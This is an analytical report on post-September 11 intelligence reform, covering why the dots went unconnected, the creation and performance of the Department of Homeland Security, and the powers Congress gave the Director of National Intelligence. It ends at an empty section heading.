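| Other police work | 6 |
| Threats or announcements by the plotters themselves | 5 |

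In a typical case, six men planned to attack the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey. In January 2006 they asked an electronics store to copy a video of their weapons training, and an employee who watched it called the police. The FBI placed two informants in the group and arrested the men 15 months later, when they tried to buy machine guns. No analyst had pieced together faint clues. Dahl concludes that the intelligence needed to stop the next attack is probably not already in the files, where a better organization could make sense of it. Somebody still has to collect it, mostly through local police work and domestic surveillance, and this raises harder questions about civil liberties than a reorganization does.

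Dahl's 2008 brief adds a comparison of two plots from 1993. In February, Islamist extremists bombed the World Trade Center. A few months later the same agencies that had missed that plot, still organized the same way, stopped another against the United Nations headquarters and other New York landmarks. They had an informant in the group, and after the first bombing they were looking for similar plots.

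Dahl acknowledges that he studied only plots that failed, so he cannot show that informants and tips were missing from the plots that succeeded. Most of his cases also differ from September 11. He noted in 2008 that none of the recent plots had involved al-Qaeda's "first team". For plots directed from abroad, he gives more weight to intelligence from abroad. In 2009, for example, Najibullah Zazi, who had trained with al-Qaeda in Pakistan, planned to bomb the New York subway. At least some of the early information about him came from British intelligence, which had intercepted e-mails to an al-Qaeda contact who was also writing to Zazi.

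Collecting intelligence is also harder to separate from sharing it than Dahl's argument suggests. A store gave the Fort Dix video to the local police, who passed it to state officials, who passed it to the FBI. If any of them had kept it to themselves, the FBI would not have received it.

### The men the CIA could name

The case of Mihdhar and Hazmi is the strongest reply to both Wohlstetter's point about noise and Dahl's about missing intelligence. By March 2000 the CIA had both men's names and evidence that they could be in the United States. This is the kind of precise information that Dahl considers most useful, and the agencies did not have to guess at its meaning. Even without a theory of the plot, anyone could see that the FBI should know about a man the CIA was already following across Asia.

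The significance of these facts was also visible before the attacks. "Mary", the FBI analyst who read the old cables in August 2001, grasped it at the time.

But officials could recognize two dangerous men without recognizing the plot, as the FBI's routine handling of the August search showed. How much an earlier warning would have achieved is also uncertain. The 9/11 Commission thought that patient surveillance of the two might have achieved more than turning them away at the border, though the FBI might have lost track of them. According to Petersen, George Tenet believed that catching them would have delayed the attack but not prevented it, because al-Qaeda would have replaced them. Tenet headed the CIA, so he had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Kean, by contrast, was confident that communication would have prevented the attack, which goes beyond the evidence.

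The case therefore supports a modest version of the popular diagnosis, that the government had important facts about identifiable people and failed to bring them together. It also supports the Commission's version, since for most of twenty months no one had the job of finding these two men.

### Warnings that reached the top

The dots metaphor also assumes that leaders would have acted if they had seen the picture. Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, questioned this in his testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11* (2026). He thought the 2004 intelligence reforms had been necessary but doubted that September 11 was fundamentally an intelligence failure. The president's daily brief of August 6, 2001 warned that bin Laden was determined to strike in the United States, and Hoffman called it the thirty-sixth such warning that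 year. He thought Israel's experience before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 also showed that even the best organized intelligence agencies are of no use if political leaders are unwilling or unable to act.

The 9/11 Commission counted 36 items related to bin Laden or al-Qaeda in the president's daily brief in 2001, up to and including August 6. The August 6 item was the first about a possible attack inside the United States. The president was therefore reminded of al-Qaeda often, but he did not receive 36 warnings of the coming attacks.

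Leaders could still have done much without knowing the date or the target. According to the 9/11 Commission, a serious review of airline security could have suggested measures such as longer no-fly lists, air marshals on domestic flights, stronger cockpit doors and new instructions for crews. Neither President Bill Clinton nor President Bush retaliated for the bombing of the *Cole*. On September 4, 2001, Clarke was still asking the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, whether the government thought al-Qaeda was "a big deal".

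Some of the blame for this indecision belongs to the intelligence agencies. Tenet later wrote that he had sent the two presidents eight personal letters about terrorism from 1998 on. But the intelligence community had not issued a National Intelligence Estimate on the subject since 1997. Such estimates are formal assessments on behalf of all the agencies, and they often force open debate. The 1997 estimate, an update of an earlier one, mentioned bin Laden in three sentences and did not mention al-Qaeda.

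Bolder policy might not have been enough by 2001 either. Clarke had pressed for action harder than almost anyone, and he conceded that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the new administration had adopted it at once. A lack of political will helps to explain why counterterrorism had so few analysts and so little priority, but not why the CIA never sent a finished draft about Mihdhar's visa to the FBI.

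### From "nobody in charge" to a new director

One can accept the Commission's diagnosis and still doubt its remedy. *The Perils of Shallow Theory* (Rovner and Long, 2005) criticized the thinking about organizations behind its proposals. The Commission took much of its model for counterterrorism from the armed forces, where the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 had put units from the separate services under joint commanders. But success in directing troops is weak evidence that central control improves intelligence, where much of the work is judging what uncertain information means. The Commission itself acknowledged that its proposed center might concentrate too much power.

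Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, made a related case in a 2005 book. According to a summary by its publisher, the Hoover Institution, he argued that the Commission exaggerated the benefits of centralization and neglected existing research on surprise attacks and organizations. Posner also thought the Commission's conclusions did not follow from its own narrative. As Petersen recounts, he saw a management problem in that narrative and thought the most sensible response was to change the managers, but the Commission proposed changing the structure instead. Posner suspected that wanting a unanimous, bipartisan report had encouraged the Commission to spread the blame evenly. Gary Schmitt argued in an essay for the same publisher that the Commission said little about how analysts reason, so it did not really explain why the dots went unconnected.

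The political scientist Amy Zegart gives the best defense of a structural diagnosis. She wrote that individuals made mistakes but "organizational deficiencies were the root cause". In her account, the intelligence community had failed to adapt to terrorism after the Cold War. Rovner and Long disputed this with her in *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (2006). Her view has an advantage over Posner's because capable people in several agencies made similar mistakes under two presidents. New managers working under the same rules and incentives might well have repeated them.

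This is an argument for changing organizations, but not necessarily for merging them. The FBI could have rewarded intelligence work and hired more analysts without a new official above it. The CIA could have given one officer lasting responsibility for Mihdhar. The evidence that nobody was in charge of particular cases is strong, but putting one director over the whole intelligence community needed separate support.

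### What pooling information can and cannot do

Few of these critics would deny that combining information can help. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much it can help, under what condition, and why rare threats are hard to find.

Suppose the government has records on 1,000,000 people, of whom 20 are plotters. One agency has a test that flags 99 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. This would be an extraordinarily good test. On average it flags 19.8 plotters, but it also flags about 10,000 innocent people:

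19.8 ÷ (19.8 + 9,999.8) ≈ 0.2 percent

Only about one flagged person in 500 is a plotter. Investigators who pursue every flag will spend nearly all their time on innocent people. If they ignore some flags, they will sometimes miss a real plotter, whose flag will look obvious after an attack.

Now suppose a second agency has an equally good test that relies on different evidence and makes its mistakes independently. An innocent person flagged by the first test is no more likely than anyone else to be flagged by the second. If investigators look only at people on both lists, 19.6 plotters remain on average, with about 100 innocent people:

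19.6 ÷ (19.6 + 100) ≈ 16 percent

Comparing the two lists cuts some 10,000 names to 120, and about one in six of those people is a plotter. Without the comparison, each agency has about 10,000 suspects and can't tell which 120 matter. The argument for connecting the dots is strong because the lists are far more valuable when someone compares them, but comparing two lists takes much less work than merging two agencies.

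Simply passing on more reports gives everyone a longer list without showing which names appear on it for more than one reason. The 9/11 Commission found that after the attacks, officials were circulating nearly every reported threat, however dubious, even to the president.

The gain also depends on the two tests being independent. If both rely on the same source, the second flags the same people as the first, so the list still has about 10,000 innocent people and the share of plotters stays near 0.2 percent. Partial overlap also removes much of the gain. If the second test repeats just a tenth of the first one's false alarms, about 1,000 innocent people remain and plotters make up only 2 percent of the list.

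| Evidence | Plotters on the list | Innocent people on the list | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 19.8 | about 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Two tests with the same source | 19.8 | about 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Two tests, a tenth of false alarms repeated | 19.6 | about 1,000 | 2% |
| Two independent tests | 19.6 | about 100 | 16% |

Real tests also miss far more than 1 percent of plotters. Perfect sharing could have drawn attention to the three hijackers the agencies had already noticed, and perhaps through them to others, but the agencies could not have matched records that did not exist. Those missing records are the strongest support for Dahl's emphasis on collection.

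The agencies did have separate kinds of evidence about Mihdhar. An intercept tied him to a suspected al-Qaeda facility, and his passport showed he could enter the United States. An error in one would not have caused an error in the other, so the two together meant much more than either alone.

In the president's brief of August 6, 2001, the CIA reported that the FBI was conducting about 70 full investigations related to al-Qaeda. Bush told the Commission he had found this heartening. But the CIA had only repeated what the FBI told it, and nobody had checked, so the brief gave him no independent confirmation.

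## What did the Department of Homeland Security bring together, and did it work as one department?

The Department of Homeland Security was the largest merger to follow September 11. It combined 22 bodies that guarded borders, airports and coasts, handled disasters, or did related research. It left out the CIA, the NSA and nearly all of the FBI, the agencies that had held most of the important facts about the hijackers.

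### From a White House office to a department

President Bush did not want a new department at first. On September 20, 2001, he announced an Office of Homeland Security in the White House and chose Tom Ridge, the governor of Pennsylvania, to run it. His executive order of October 8 also created a Homeland Security Council to coordinate the executive branch's work against attacks (Deseret News, 2026).

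Ridge had a staff of about fifty and no agencies of his own. In *The Disaster after 9/11*, the sociologist Charles Perrow (2006) writes that Ridge expected real authority but soon complained of having to clear everything with the president's chief of staff. Ridge also did not control the money. An internal budget document dated October 12, 2001 shows that the White House had cut an FBI request for extra counterterrorism funds from $1.5 billion to $531 million. Much like the Director of Central Intelligence, Ridge had to coordinate agencies whose budgets and staff other people controlled.

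Congress had its own reasons to object to Ridge's role as an adviser. The Senate had not confirmed him, and PBS (2002) reported that he had been able to refuse requests to appear before committees. Senator Joseph Lieberman and others argued from the start that he needed a budget and legal powers.

Two commissions had proposed alternatives before the attacks. In December 2000, the Gilmore Commission, a panel on domestic terrorism, proposed that Congress create a coordinator in the White House. It also wanted a single powerful oversight committee in each chamber. The Hart-Rudman Commission on national security proposed a full department in 2001, and Lieberman's bill adopted that idea. A department gave Congress control over its budget and a vote on who led it, without requiring committee chairs to surrender much power.

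President Bush (2002) changed course on June 6, 2002, when he proposed the department in his *Address to the Nation on the Proposed Department of Homeland Security*. He said that as many as a hundred agencies had some responsibility for homeland security and "no one has final accountability". The 9/11 Commission reached a similar conclusion two years later. The new department's four tasks would be to control the borders, to help states and cities respond to emergencies, to develop defenses against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and to review intelligence from every agency and produce "a single daily picture of threats against our homeland".

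Perrow repeats a cynical explanation for the reversal from Richard Clarke, the former White House counterterrorism coordinator. Clarke thought a department would be unmanageable, but both houses of Congress strongly supported one. In his account, if Bush kept opposing it, he would get the department anyway, and the main law passed in response to September 11 would carry the name of Lieberman, the Democrats' vice-presidential candidate in 2000. This may explain why Bush gave in, but not why his plan included even more agencies than Lieberman's. Bush's plan covered nearly 170,000 employees and a budget of $37.4 billion.

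The House passed the Homeland Security Act by 295 votes to 132 on July 26. Agreement then broke down, partly because Bush demanded limits on the union rights of employees moving to the department, according to Michigan Public's *'Homeland Security' has spawned political insecurity since DHS was born* (2026). The Senate passed the Act by 90 to 9 on November 19, and Bush signed it on November 25. Most of the agencies moved on March 1, 2003.

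### What moved and what stayed out

The Department of Homeland Security's *History* lists the bodies it absorbed. They fall into six kinds of work.

| Work | Bodies absorbed | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Borders and immigration | Customs Service; INS; part of the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service | Treasury; Justice; Agriculture |
| Aviation and the sea | Transportation Security Administration (TSA); Coast Guard | Transportation |
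| Protection and police training | Secret Service; Federal Protective Service; Federal Law Enforcement Training Center | Treasury; General Services Administration; Treasury |
| Emergencies | Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA); medical stockpile and disaster medical teams; four smaller response and preparedness offices | Independent; Health and Human Services; Energy, Justice and the FBI |
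| Science | Two Energy Department programs; a biological defense center; the Plum Island Animal Disease Center | Energy; Defense; Agriculture |
| Infrastructure and networks | Four offices for computer security, communications and energy supply | General Services Administration; Defense; the FBI; Energy |

The merger also split up existing agencies. The INS had both enforced immigration law and granted visa holders their legal status, and the department divided that work among three new agencies. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) took the border inspectors from the INS, Customs and Agriculture, along with the Border Patrol. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) took the investigators and the officers who detain and deport people. A third agency handled applications for immigration benefits.

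The department received only two small offices from the FBI, one for infrastructure protection and one for domestic preparedness. Perrow writes that most observers thought the intelligence agencies were too powerful to move into the department. He also cites Amy Zegart's argument that agencies working on foreign affairs answer more to the president than to Congress, so a president has less reason to hand them over.

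The Homeland Security Act did little about the failures in the Mihdhar and Hazmi case, because it left the CIA and the FBI as separate as before. The agencies it merged had mostly been waiting for information from those two.

### The intelligence hub that went elsewhere

Bush had promised that the department would bring all threat information together. But on January 28, 2003, four days after it formally opened, he announced a Terrorist Threat Integration Center to do this. The center began work in May under the Director of Central Intelligence, and Homeland Security was only one of the agencies that contributed staff and information. It later became part of the National Counterterrorism Center.

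The department also lost the job of combining the government's terrorist watchlists, which Ridge had said it would do. An FBI-led unit, the Terrorist Screening Center, took it over, although the department's inspector general, Clark Kent Ervin, thought the Act had given the job to Homeland Security. According to Government Executive's *Unconnected Dots*, published more than two years after the Act, the department was not receiving large amounts of intelligence on terrorism. It had trouble hiring analysts with security clearances, its leaders had not asserted themselves, and the law did not force other agencies to share their responsibilities or information, which the FBI was especially reluctant to do.

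The department also struggled to attract staff. Perrow reports that more than fifteen candidates declined to apply to head its intelligence unit. The administration planned to transfer 795 people from the FBI's cybersecurity office, but only 22 went. The department communicated even its own warnings poorly, and some federal and state agencies learned from CNN that it had raised the national alert level.

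The merger therefore gave the department no authority over information held outside it. Bush's new center was a smaller step that brought analysts together without merging their agencies, and it came closer to addressing the original complaint.

### A difficult start

The new department had 180,000 employees and 650 separate computer systems. Its headquarters began in the basement of a Navy building, and some offices had no telephones for weeks. Much of its advertised $40 billion was not new money. About a third went to other agencies such as the Pentagon, and five of the absorbed agencies brought $19 billion with them.

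The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the department on its "high risk" list in 2003. Several of the agencies the department absorbed had already been on the list. A White House budget office review rated only four of 33 homeland security programs "effective". In January 2005, the GAO added government-wide sharing of security information to its list.

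Congress merged the agencies but did not consolidate its own committees. According to Perrow, who cites the Gilmore Commission's work, 88 committees and subcommittees had some responsibility for counterterrorism before the attacks. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that the department's leaders had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees. Ridge said that he and his senior aides testified 160 times in the first year, and that staff gave more than 1,300 briefings, each taking a day or two to prepare.

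There was a case for keeping so many committees. Perrow, who otherwise harshly criticizes congressional committees for protecting their jurisdictions, points out that a committee overseeing the Coast Guard can publicize a shortage of boats when the Coast Guard cannot. A single powerful committee might have suppressed such complaints. But committee members also used their positions to direct money to their own constituencies. Under an early formula for security grants, Wyoming received $61 per resident, New York $25 and California $14. In December 2004 the department partly got around this with a new formula for cities, which raised New York City's grant from $47 million to $208 million.

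Perrow argues more broadly that central control was the wrong remedy. An organization can give detailed orders from the top if its work is fairly uniform. The department had to manage border searches, floods, animal diseases and fishing rules, so the people doing each job needed freedom to use their own expertise. He would have left the agencies where they were and had a White House official set priorities, check that agencies shared information, and threaten budgets and careers if they did not.

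Perrow illustrates the problem with the anthrax letters of late 2001. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) knew anthrax as a disease of farm animals. They suddenly needed the FBI but had no regular contact with it. One official got through because she had happened to befriend an FBI agent at a conference a year earlier. He thinks joint exercises and meetings would create such contacts more reliably than a reorganization would.

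Bush tried Perrow's preferred alternative, a White House coordinator, for about nine months, but the office achieved little. Perrow blames the president's lack of interest, but an arrangement that works only with an unusually committed president is fragile. He also judged the department after only three years, though he says himself that mergers of private companies take five to seven years to work and that government mergers are harder. In 2013 the GAO found enough progress to narrow its high-risk label from the department's whole transformation to its management functions.

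### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

FEMA had been an independent agency that mostly dealt with natural disasters. Before the merger, a Brookings Institution report warned that moving it into the department might improve its response to terrorism but would divert time and attention from floods and storms. James Witt, a respected former head of FEMA, also opposed the move. Representative Richard Armey tried to write into the bill that natural disasters would remain FEMA's main job, but the White House objected.

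In July 2005 the second secretary, Michael Chertoff, reorganized the department and abolished three of its original directorates. He also took away FEMA's responsibility for preventing catastrophes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. On August 29, Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast, flooding New Orleans and killing more than a thousand people. The federal response was slow and disorganized.

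Perrow finds it "plausible" that FEMA's absorption, the department's emphasis on terrorism and the administration's neglect of natural disasters explain much of the failure. Later inquiries found that officials had moved substantial funds from natural disasters to terrorism. But inexperienced political appointees also led FEMA, and a president could have appointed them to an independent agency too.

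The Coast Guard's success in New Orleans complicates the case against the merger, because it shows that joining the department was not enough to ruin an agency's disaster response. The Coast Guard had joined on the same day as FEMA, and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar notes in *Running Aground* (2007) that it rescued nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in the city. But it had kept its own crews, boats and helicopters, while FEMA depended on other agencies and had lost part of its job.

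Congress partly undid the change in 2006. It gave disaster preparedness back to FEMA, kept the agency inside the department, and restricted the secretary's power to reduce the agency's functions.

### Did the merger serve another purpose?

Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) argue in *Crisis Bureaucracy* that the neglect of duties such as flood preparation was partly the purpose of the reorganization. They accept that Bush did not want to lose a major legislative battle, but think he made the department so large mainly to advance domestic policies unrelated to security.

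They propose an indirect mechanism. An administration that wants less environmental or safety regulation can ask Congress to cut it, but the cuts are visible and people who benefit from the rules will resist. After an attack, it can instead move the regulator into a security department and add security duties without the money for them. Managers then have to take staff and equipment from older work, such as protecting clean water and boating safety, because they know their superiors will judge them mostly on terrorism. That work shrinks without anyone having to vote to cut it.

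Cohen and her co-authors find the White House's choices hard to explain unless it wanted to affect the agencies' other work. They note that the administration pressed for the largest possible department although some of its own aides had warned of the security risks of a merger, and that legislators and employees openly discussed the threat to the agencies' older duties. They also note that the White House promised the merger would need no additional money while considering even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration for inclusion.

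The Coast Guard is their most detailed example. Besides defending ports, it enforces fishing rules, inspects ships and limits oil spills. A House committee voted to keep it out of the department because members feared this work would be lost, but the administration prevailed. Cuéllar reports that the Coast Guard's annual spending on environmental protection fell from more than $250 million in 2001 to less than $150 million in 2005. By the department's own figures, the share of its resources for work other than homeland security fell from 40 percent in 2003 to 10 percent in 2006.

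The timing weakens the argument. In the year to March 2003, Coast Guard boats and aircraft spent 64 percent fewer hours on environmental protection and 43 percent fewer on marine safety, but the Coast Guard did not join the department until that March. The attacks had already forced it to guard ports and escort ships, and it would have had to neglect something whichever department it was in. Cuéllar acknowledges the early drop but argues that the merger made it persist.

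Bush's motives are harder to establish. A president who only wanted to outdo Lieberman, or who believed a bigger department would make the country safer, might have made the same choices. The paper leaves it to historians to decide how far he and his advisers deliberately set out to weaken the older programs. There is better evidence that the merger weakened those programs than that he intended it to. Whatever the motive, agencies that join a larger body with one urgent mission can lose capacity for their other work.

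### The case for the department

Federal News Network's *Transforming homeland security* reports that the department's defenders argued that the lack of an attack on American soil since September 11 showed it had worked. This is weak evidence, because the government was also fighting al-Qaeda abroad, expanding surveillance and strengthening cockpit doors. Later attacks inside the United States have also made the claim harder to defend.

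Specific improvements are more persuasive. Just Security's *How the United States Is Undoing the Post-9/11 Security Architecture* says that more than $1 trillion of spending on the department, together with wars and other programs, led to safer airports, better disaster relief and the fusion centers, which the department supports. In 2006, Perrow considered the country "somewhat safer", but he thought the government could have improved borders, aviation and immigration checks without any reorganization.

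He has a strong point about aviation. Congress created the TSA in November 2001, a year before the Homeland Security Act, and it took over airport screening while still part of the Transportation Department. The merger deserves more credit at the border. In 2001 a traveler entering the country might meet inspectors from Justice, Treasury and Agriculture. Since 2003 they have all worked for CBP, so one supervisor can decide which arrivals need a closer look. These inspectors already did similar work in the same places, so they were much better candidates for a merger than the Coast Guard and an animal disease laboratory.

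### The department in 2025 and 2026

The department now has more staff and money than ever. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Lapses in DHS Appropriations* (2026), the department's September 2025 plan listed about 272,000 employees, compared with an average of 243,000 in earlier plans. A 2025 law gave the department more than $190 billion on top of its annual budget, and another in June 2026 added almost $70 billion, mainly for CBP and ICE.

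This money has shifted the department's focus toward immigration enforcement. A report published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2026) accuses the Trump administration of weakening the country's defenses by misdirecting resources and letting ideology decide what counts as terrorism. The report is openly hostile to the administration, but its complaint resembles the one about the Coast Guard twenty years earlier. This time immigration is crowding out other work, which critics say includes counterterrorism.

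Annual funding has meanwhile broken down. In the department's first years, its budget was usually among the first that Congress passed. In the 2026 fiscal year, its funding lapsed three times, once for 43 days along with the rest of the government and once for 76 days on its own, as Democrats demanded changes to the department. Congress ended the longer lapse on April 30 by funding all of the department except ICE and the Border Patrol, which waited until June 10. The department's annual budget law had never before left out some of its agencies.

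The lapses affected its agencies very differently:

- The administration used money from the 2025 law to pay 70,000 law enforcement officers, including those of CBP and ICE.
- Airport screeners went unpaid for most of the time.
- The cybersecurity agency sent home about 60 percent of its staff.
- The Coast Guard built up a backlog of 15,000 credentials for merchant sailors.

Twenty-three years after the merger, a shared secretary did not give these agencies a shared budget or protect them equally.

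Salon's *Not just ICE* (2026) reported during the shutdown that critics on the left and right have asked whether other agencies should take over the department's work. When President Trump dismissed Secretary Kristi Noem in 2026, Paul Rosenzweig, a former department official under Bush, called the change "cosmetic" and said the department's leader was not the problem, according to AlterNet's *Republican security expert calls for overhaul of Trump's 'rogue agencies'*.

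Representative Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, has gone furthest. In June she described a plan to turn the department's main components into more independent, standalone bodies, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *A plan to dismantle DHS is moving from idea to legislation*. The bill she introduced in October would instead abolish ICE and CBP along with the department, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Rep. Delia Ramirez Introduces Landmark Bill to Abolish DHS, ICE, and CBP*. It would also create another cabinet department, for "community safety", according to Stapleton (2026), in *Legislation proposed to dismantle DHS, divert funding*, so it would not simply restore the arrangement of 2001. The bill has not become law.

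## How much power did the Director of National Intelligence get?

The creation of the Department of Homeland Security left the CIA, the NSA and nearly all of the FBI where they were. In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission proposed a "National Intelligence Director" to oversee all the intelligence agencies and a National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) to analyze terrorism intelligence and plan the government's response. Congress created both in December, naming the new post Director of National Intelligence (DNI). The DNI had more power than the old Director of Central Intelligence (DCI) but a good deal less than the Commission wanted.

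### The model from the armed forces

The Commission took its model from the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which separated preparing military forces from commanding them in the field. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps recruit, train and equip their people, then assign them to a joint commander, such as the head of Central Command. That commander can use ships, aircraft and troops in a single plan without bargaining with each service. The law also required officers to work outside their own service to win promotion. The Commission believed this had transformed the Pentagon's culture.

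Donald Rumsfeld, Bush's secretary of defense, reminded the Commission that the military services had needed to "give up some of their turf" to achieve this. He thought the executive branch was now as divided as the services had been, and he wondered whether its agencies should do the same.

The 9/11 Commission applied the model to intelligence as follows:

- The CIA, the Pentagon's intelligence agencies and the domestic agencies would act like the military services, hiring and training people and buying equipment. An official from each of these three groups would also be one of the new director's deputies.
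- National centers for subjects such as terrorism, weapons proliferation and China would act like the joint commands. They would draw on every agency to analyze their subject and plan intelligence operations.
- The director would be over both, as the secretary of defense is over both the services and the joint commands.

Unlike the other centers, the counterterrorism center would also plan operations outside intelligence. It would assign tasks to agencies and check that they were done, but the agencies would still carry out the operations.

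The Commission also argued that the country needed a joint center because it had too few skilled analysts for agencies to duplicate each other's work. By 2004 the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, Homeland Security and the new Terrorist Threat Integration Center each had a unit analyzing terrorism, and the FBI was building its own. The Commission wanted the NCTC to absorb many of the terrorism analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. This would have made better use of scarce analysts, but fewer of them would have been checking the same evidence independently.

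The Commission preferred a separate post to a stronger DCI, partly because the new director would have to oversee intelligence collection inside the United States, a role that law and custom had kept from the head of the CIA. The director would also divide money among the agencies, so he should not run one of them. But the Commission acknowledged that a director without a major agency might have "a weaker base of support".

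### What the Commission asked for and what Congress gave

Congress created the post in the *National Security Intelligence Reform Act of 2004*, the first part of the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Director of National Intelligence Statutory Authorities* (2011) compares the DNI's powers with those of the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI).

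| Power | The Commission's proposal | The 2004 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Congress gives the national intelligence budget to the director, who distributes it | The director decides the budget and directs the release of funds, but the money goes through the departments |
| Agency heads | The director approves nominees and submits them to the president | Department heads choose them, but need the director's agreement |
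| Common standards | The director sets rules for staff, technology and information sharing | Much the same, with control over some technology purchases |
| Place in government | Inside the Executive Office of the President | Outside it, by law |
| Counterterrorism planning | The NCTC plans joint operations, and its head reports to the director | The NCTC plans joint operations, but its head reports to the president on them and to the director on intelligence |

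The DNI gained a lot of power over money. A DCI could only "facilitate" the preparation of the intelligence budget, and one senior intelligence official told the Congressional Research Service that DCIs had spent years "pressing [their] nose against the glass". The DNI can "develop and determine" the budget. The White House budget office must release the money as the DNI directs, so the DNI can withhold funds from an agency that ignores his priorities. If a department's financial officer disobeys the DNI's instructions, the DNI has to tell the president and Congress within 15 days.

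The DNI has less freedom to move money once Congress has approved it. A DCI could transfer funds between agencies only if nobody affected objected. The DNI can overrule objections if the White House budget office agrees, but the 2004 Act limited how much he could take from a department or agency in one year. The total had to be less than $150 million and less than 5 percent of its national intelligence money. The dollar limit gives him the least flexibility with the biggest agencies. For example, he could move less than 1.5 percent of a $10 billion budget. To exceed either limit, he needs the consent of the department head, or of the CIA director in the CIA's case.

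Some intelligence spending is also outside the DNI's budget. Congress provided $106.3 billion for intelligence in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)*. Of this, $76.5 billion was for the national program that the DNI manages. The other $29.8 billion was for military intelligence, for which the DNI only takes part in the Pentagon's planning.

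The DNI also gained some power over appointments. Before 2004 the secretary of defense had to ask for the DCI's agreement before recommending someone to run the NSA or the satellite agencies, but could go ahead without it. Now the secretary needs the DNI's agreement, and if they disagree, either can take the matter to the president. The same rule covers the intelligence chiefs at State, Energy, Treasury, Homeland Security and the FBI. It does not cover the Defense Intelligence Agency, although the Commission had wanted the DNI to approve that nominee too. Nor does it let the DNI dismiss an agency head who has stopped cooperating.

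Congress followed the Commission's plan most closely on common standards. The 2004 Act required the DNI to set security and technology rules for all the agencies and to make each accept the others' security clearances. It also required him to have agencies write reports so that they could remove details about sources and let more people read the rest, as the Commission had suggested. Agencies may rely on any central hub to pass information on, so under another clause, sending information to the DNI or the NCTC does not normally fulfill an agency's duty to give it to another department. Without this rule, a CIA officer could send the NCTC a report like the one about Mihdhar's visa and assume that the FBI would hear of it.

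The law also borrowed career rules from Goldwater-Nichols. The DNI can require service in more than one agency for promotion to certain posts. People who go to work for the DNI's office or its centers must be promoted at least as often as colleagues who stay at their home agency. These rules address a problem from before the attacks, when FBI and CIA staff had little to gain from helping each other.

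Two of the DNI's instructions are hard to reconcile. He must eliminate "unnecessary duplication" in the intelligence community, but he must also make sure the agencies regularly produce competing analyses. It is mostly up to him to decide which duplication is useful.

The DNI can also direct what the agencies collect and analyze, and settle conflicts between them. But the secretary of defense can still direct collection under plans the two officials have agreed on. The DNI can set priorities for FISA surveillance, but cannot order a wiretap or search under FISA unless another law or a presidential order allows it.

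The Commission complained that too many agencies could "say no to change". It wanted the director in the Executive Office, which houses the president's closest advisers, and on a committee that could settle disputes among agencies. Congress instead barred the DNI from the Executive Office and, from October 2008, barred his office from sharing premises with any other intelligence agency. The 2004 Act also says that intelligence should be "independent of political considerations", and a DNI who works away from the president's political advisers may find it easier to bring bad news. But the distance may also make it harder to get the president's help against a cabinet secretary.

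Bush had already created the NCTC by executive order when Congress wrote it into law. Senator Joseph Lieberman told the Senate that the NCTC's planners would cover the whole executive branch, from the military commands to the Department of Health and Human Services. This was a much broader scope than that of the DCI's old Counterterrorist Center, which had authority only within the intelligence community. But the DCI had complete control of that center, while the NCTC's head has two superiors. In 2005 a presidential commission on weapons intelligence expressed concern about the NCTC's "hybrid character", according to the Congressional Research Service.

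These changes copied Goldwater-Nichols only in part. The 2004 Act created joint centers and encouraged joint careers, but it did not create an equivalent of the secretary of defense, to whom both the services and the joint commanders answer. The NSA is still part of the Defense Department and the FBI part of the Justice Department, so their leaders answer to the heads of those departments as well as to the DNI.

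### Bargaining over the Pentagon's agencies

The 9/11 Commission observed that earlier intelligence reforms had failed because presidents did not support them, the director of central intelligence or the secretary of defense opposed them, or the proposals lacked merit. In 2004 it was much harder for a president to withhold support. The Commission published its report on July 22, during a presidential campaign. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, quickly endorsed its recommendations, and on August 2 President Bush announced that he also wanted a national intelligence director. Relatives of people killed on September 11 had earlier campaigned for the Commission's creation, and they now lobbied Congress to adopt its proposals.

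The Senate moved fast, and on September 22 its Governmental Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill by Senators Susan Collins and Joseph Lieberman. Its report, *Senate Report 108-359* (2004), described the aim as turning a Cold War structure into "an integrated enterprise".

By then almost everyone accepted that there should be a director. The main dispute was about how much authority he should have, especially over the budgets of the big Pentagon agencies. The secretary of defense controlled most of the money, so he had the most to lose. But the Pentagon also had a serious military argument. Since the 1991 Gulf War, American forces had come to depend on satellites for precision warfare. A director who answered to the president might redirect a satellite from a battlefield to a diplomatic problem when soldiers needed it.

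Representative Duncan Hunter, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, pressed this argument after the election. In November he rejected a House-Senate compromise, and the House leadership postponed the vote. Negotiators then agreed on language to protect the military chain of command, and Congress passed the Act in early December, by 336 votes to 75 in the House and 89 to 2 in the Senate.

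The election had therefore helped put the reform on the agenda, but it cannot fully explain why the reform passed, because the final votes came five weeks later. The families were still lobbying then and Bush still wanted a bill, so it is hard to separate the effect of their pressure from his. In 1992, the Defense Department had helped defeat a proposal for a national director, but in 2004 its allies in Congress could only delay the new post and limit its powers.

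The protective language became section 1018 of the Act, which required the president to issue guidelines so that the DNI would use his powers in a way that "respects and does not abrogate" the legal responsibilities of department heads. A secretary who disliked one of the DNI's decisions could therefore argue that it interfered with his duties. Congress also required the DNI to ensure that the Pentagon's agencies had enough money to meet the military's needs for national intelligence.

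By December 2011 no president had issued the guidelines. According to the Congressional Research Service, some people thought this was because DNIs had never used their powers forcefully enough for the Pentagon to demand protection. Others believed that guidelines could weaken the DNI further. The clause could matter even if no one formally used it, because a DNI who expected the secretary of defense to invoke it might avoid the fight.

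### Weak powers, or cautious directors?

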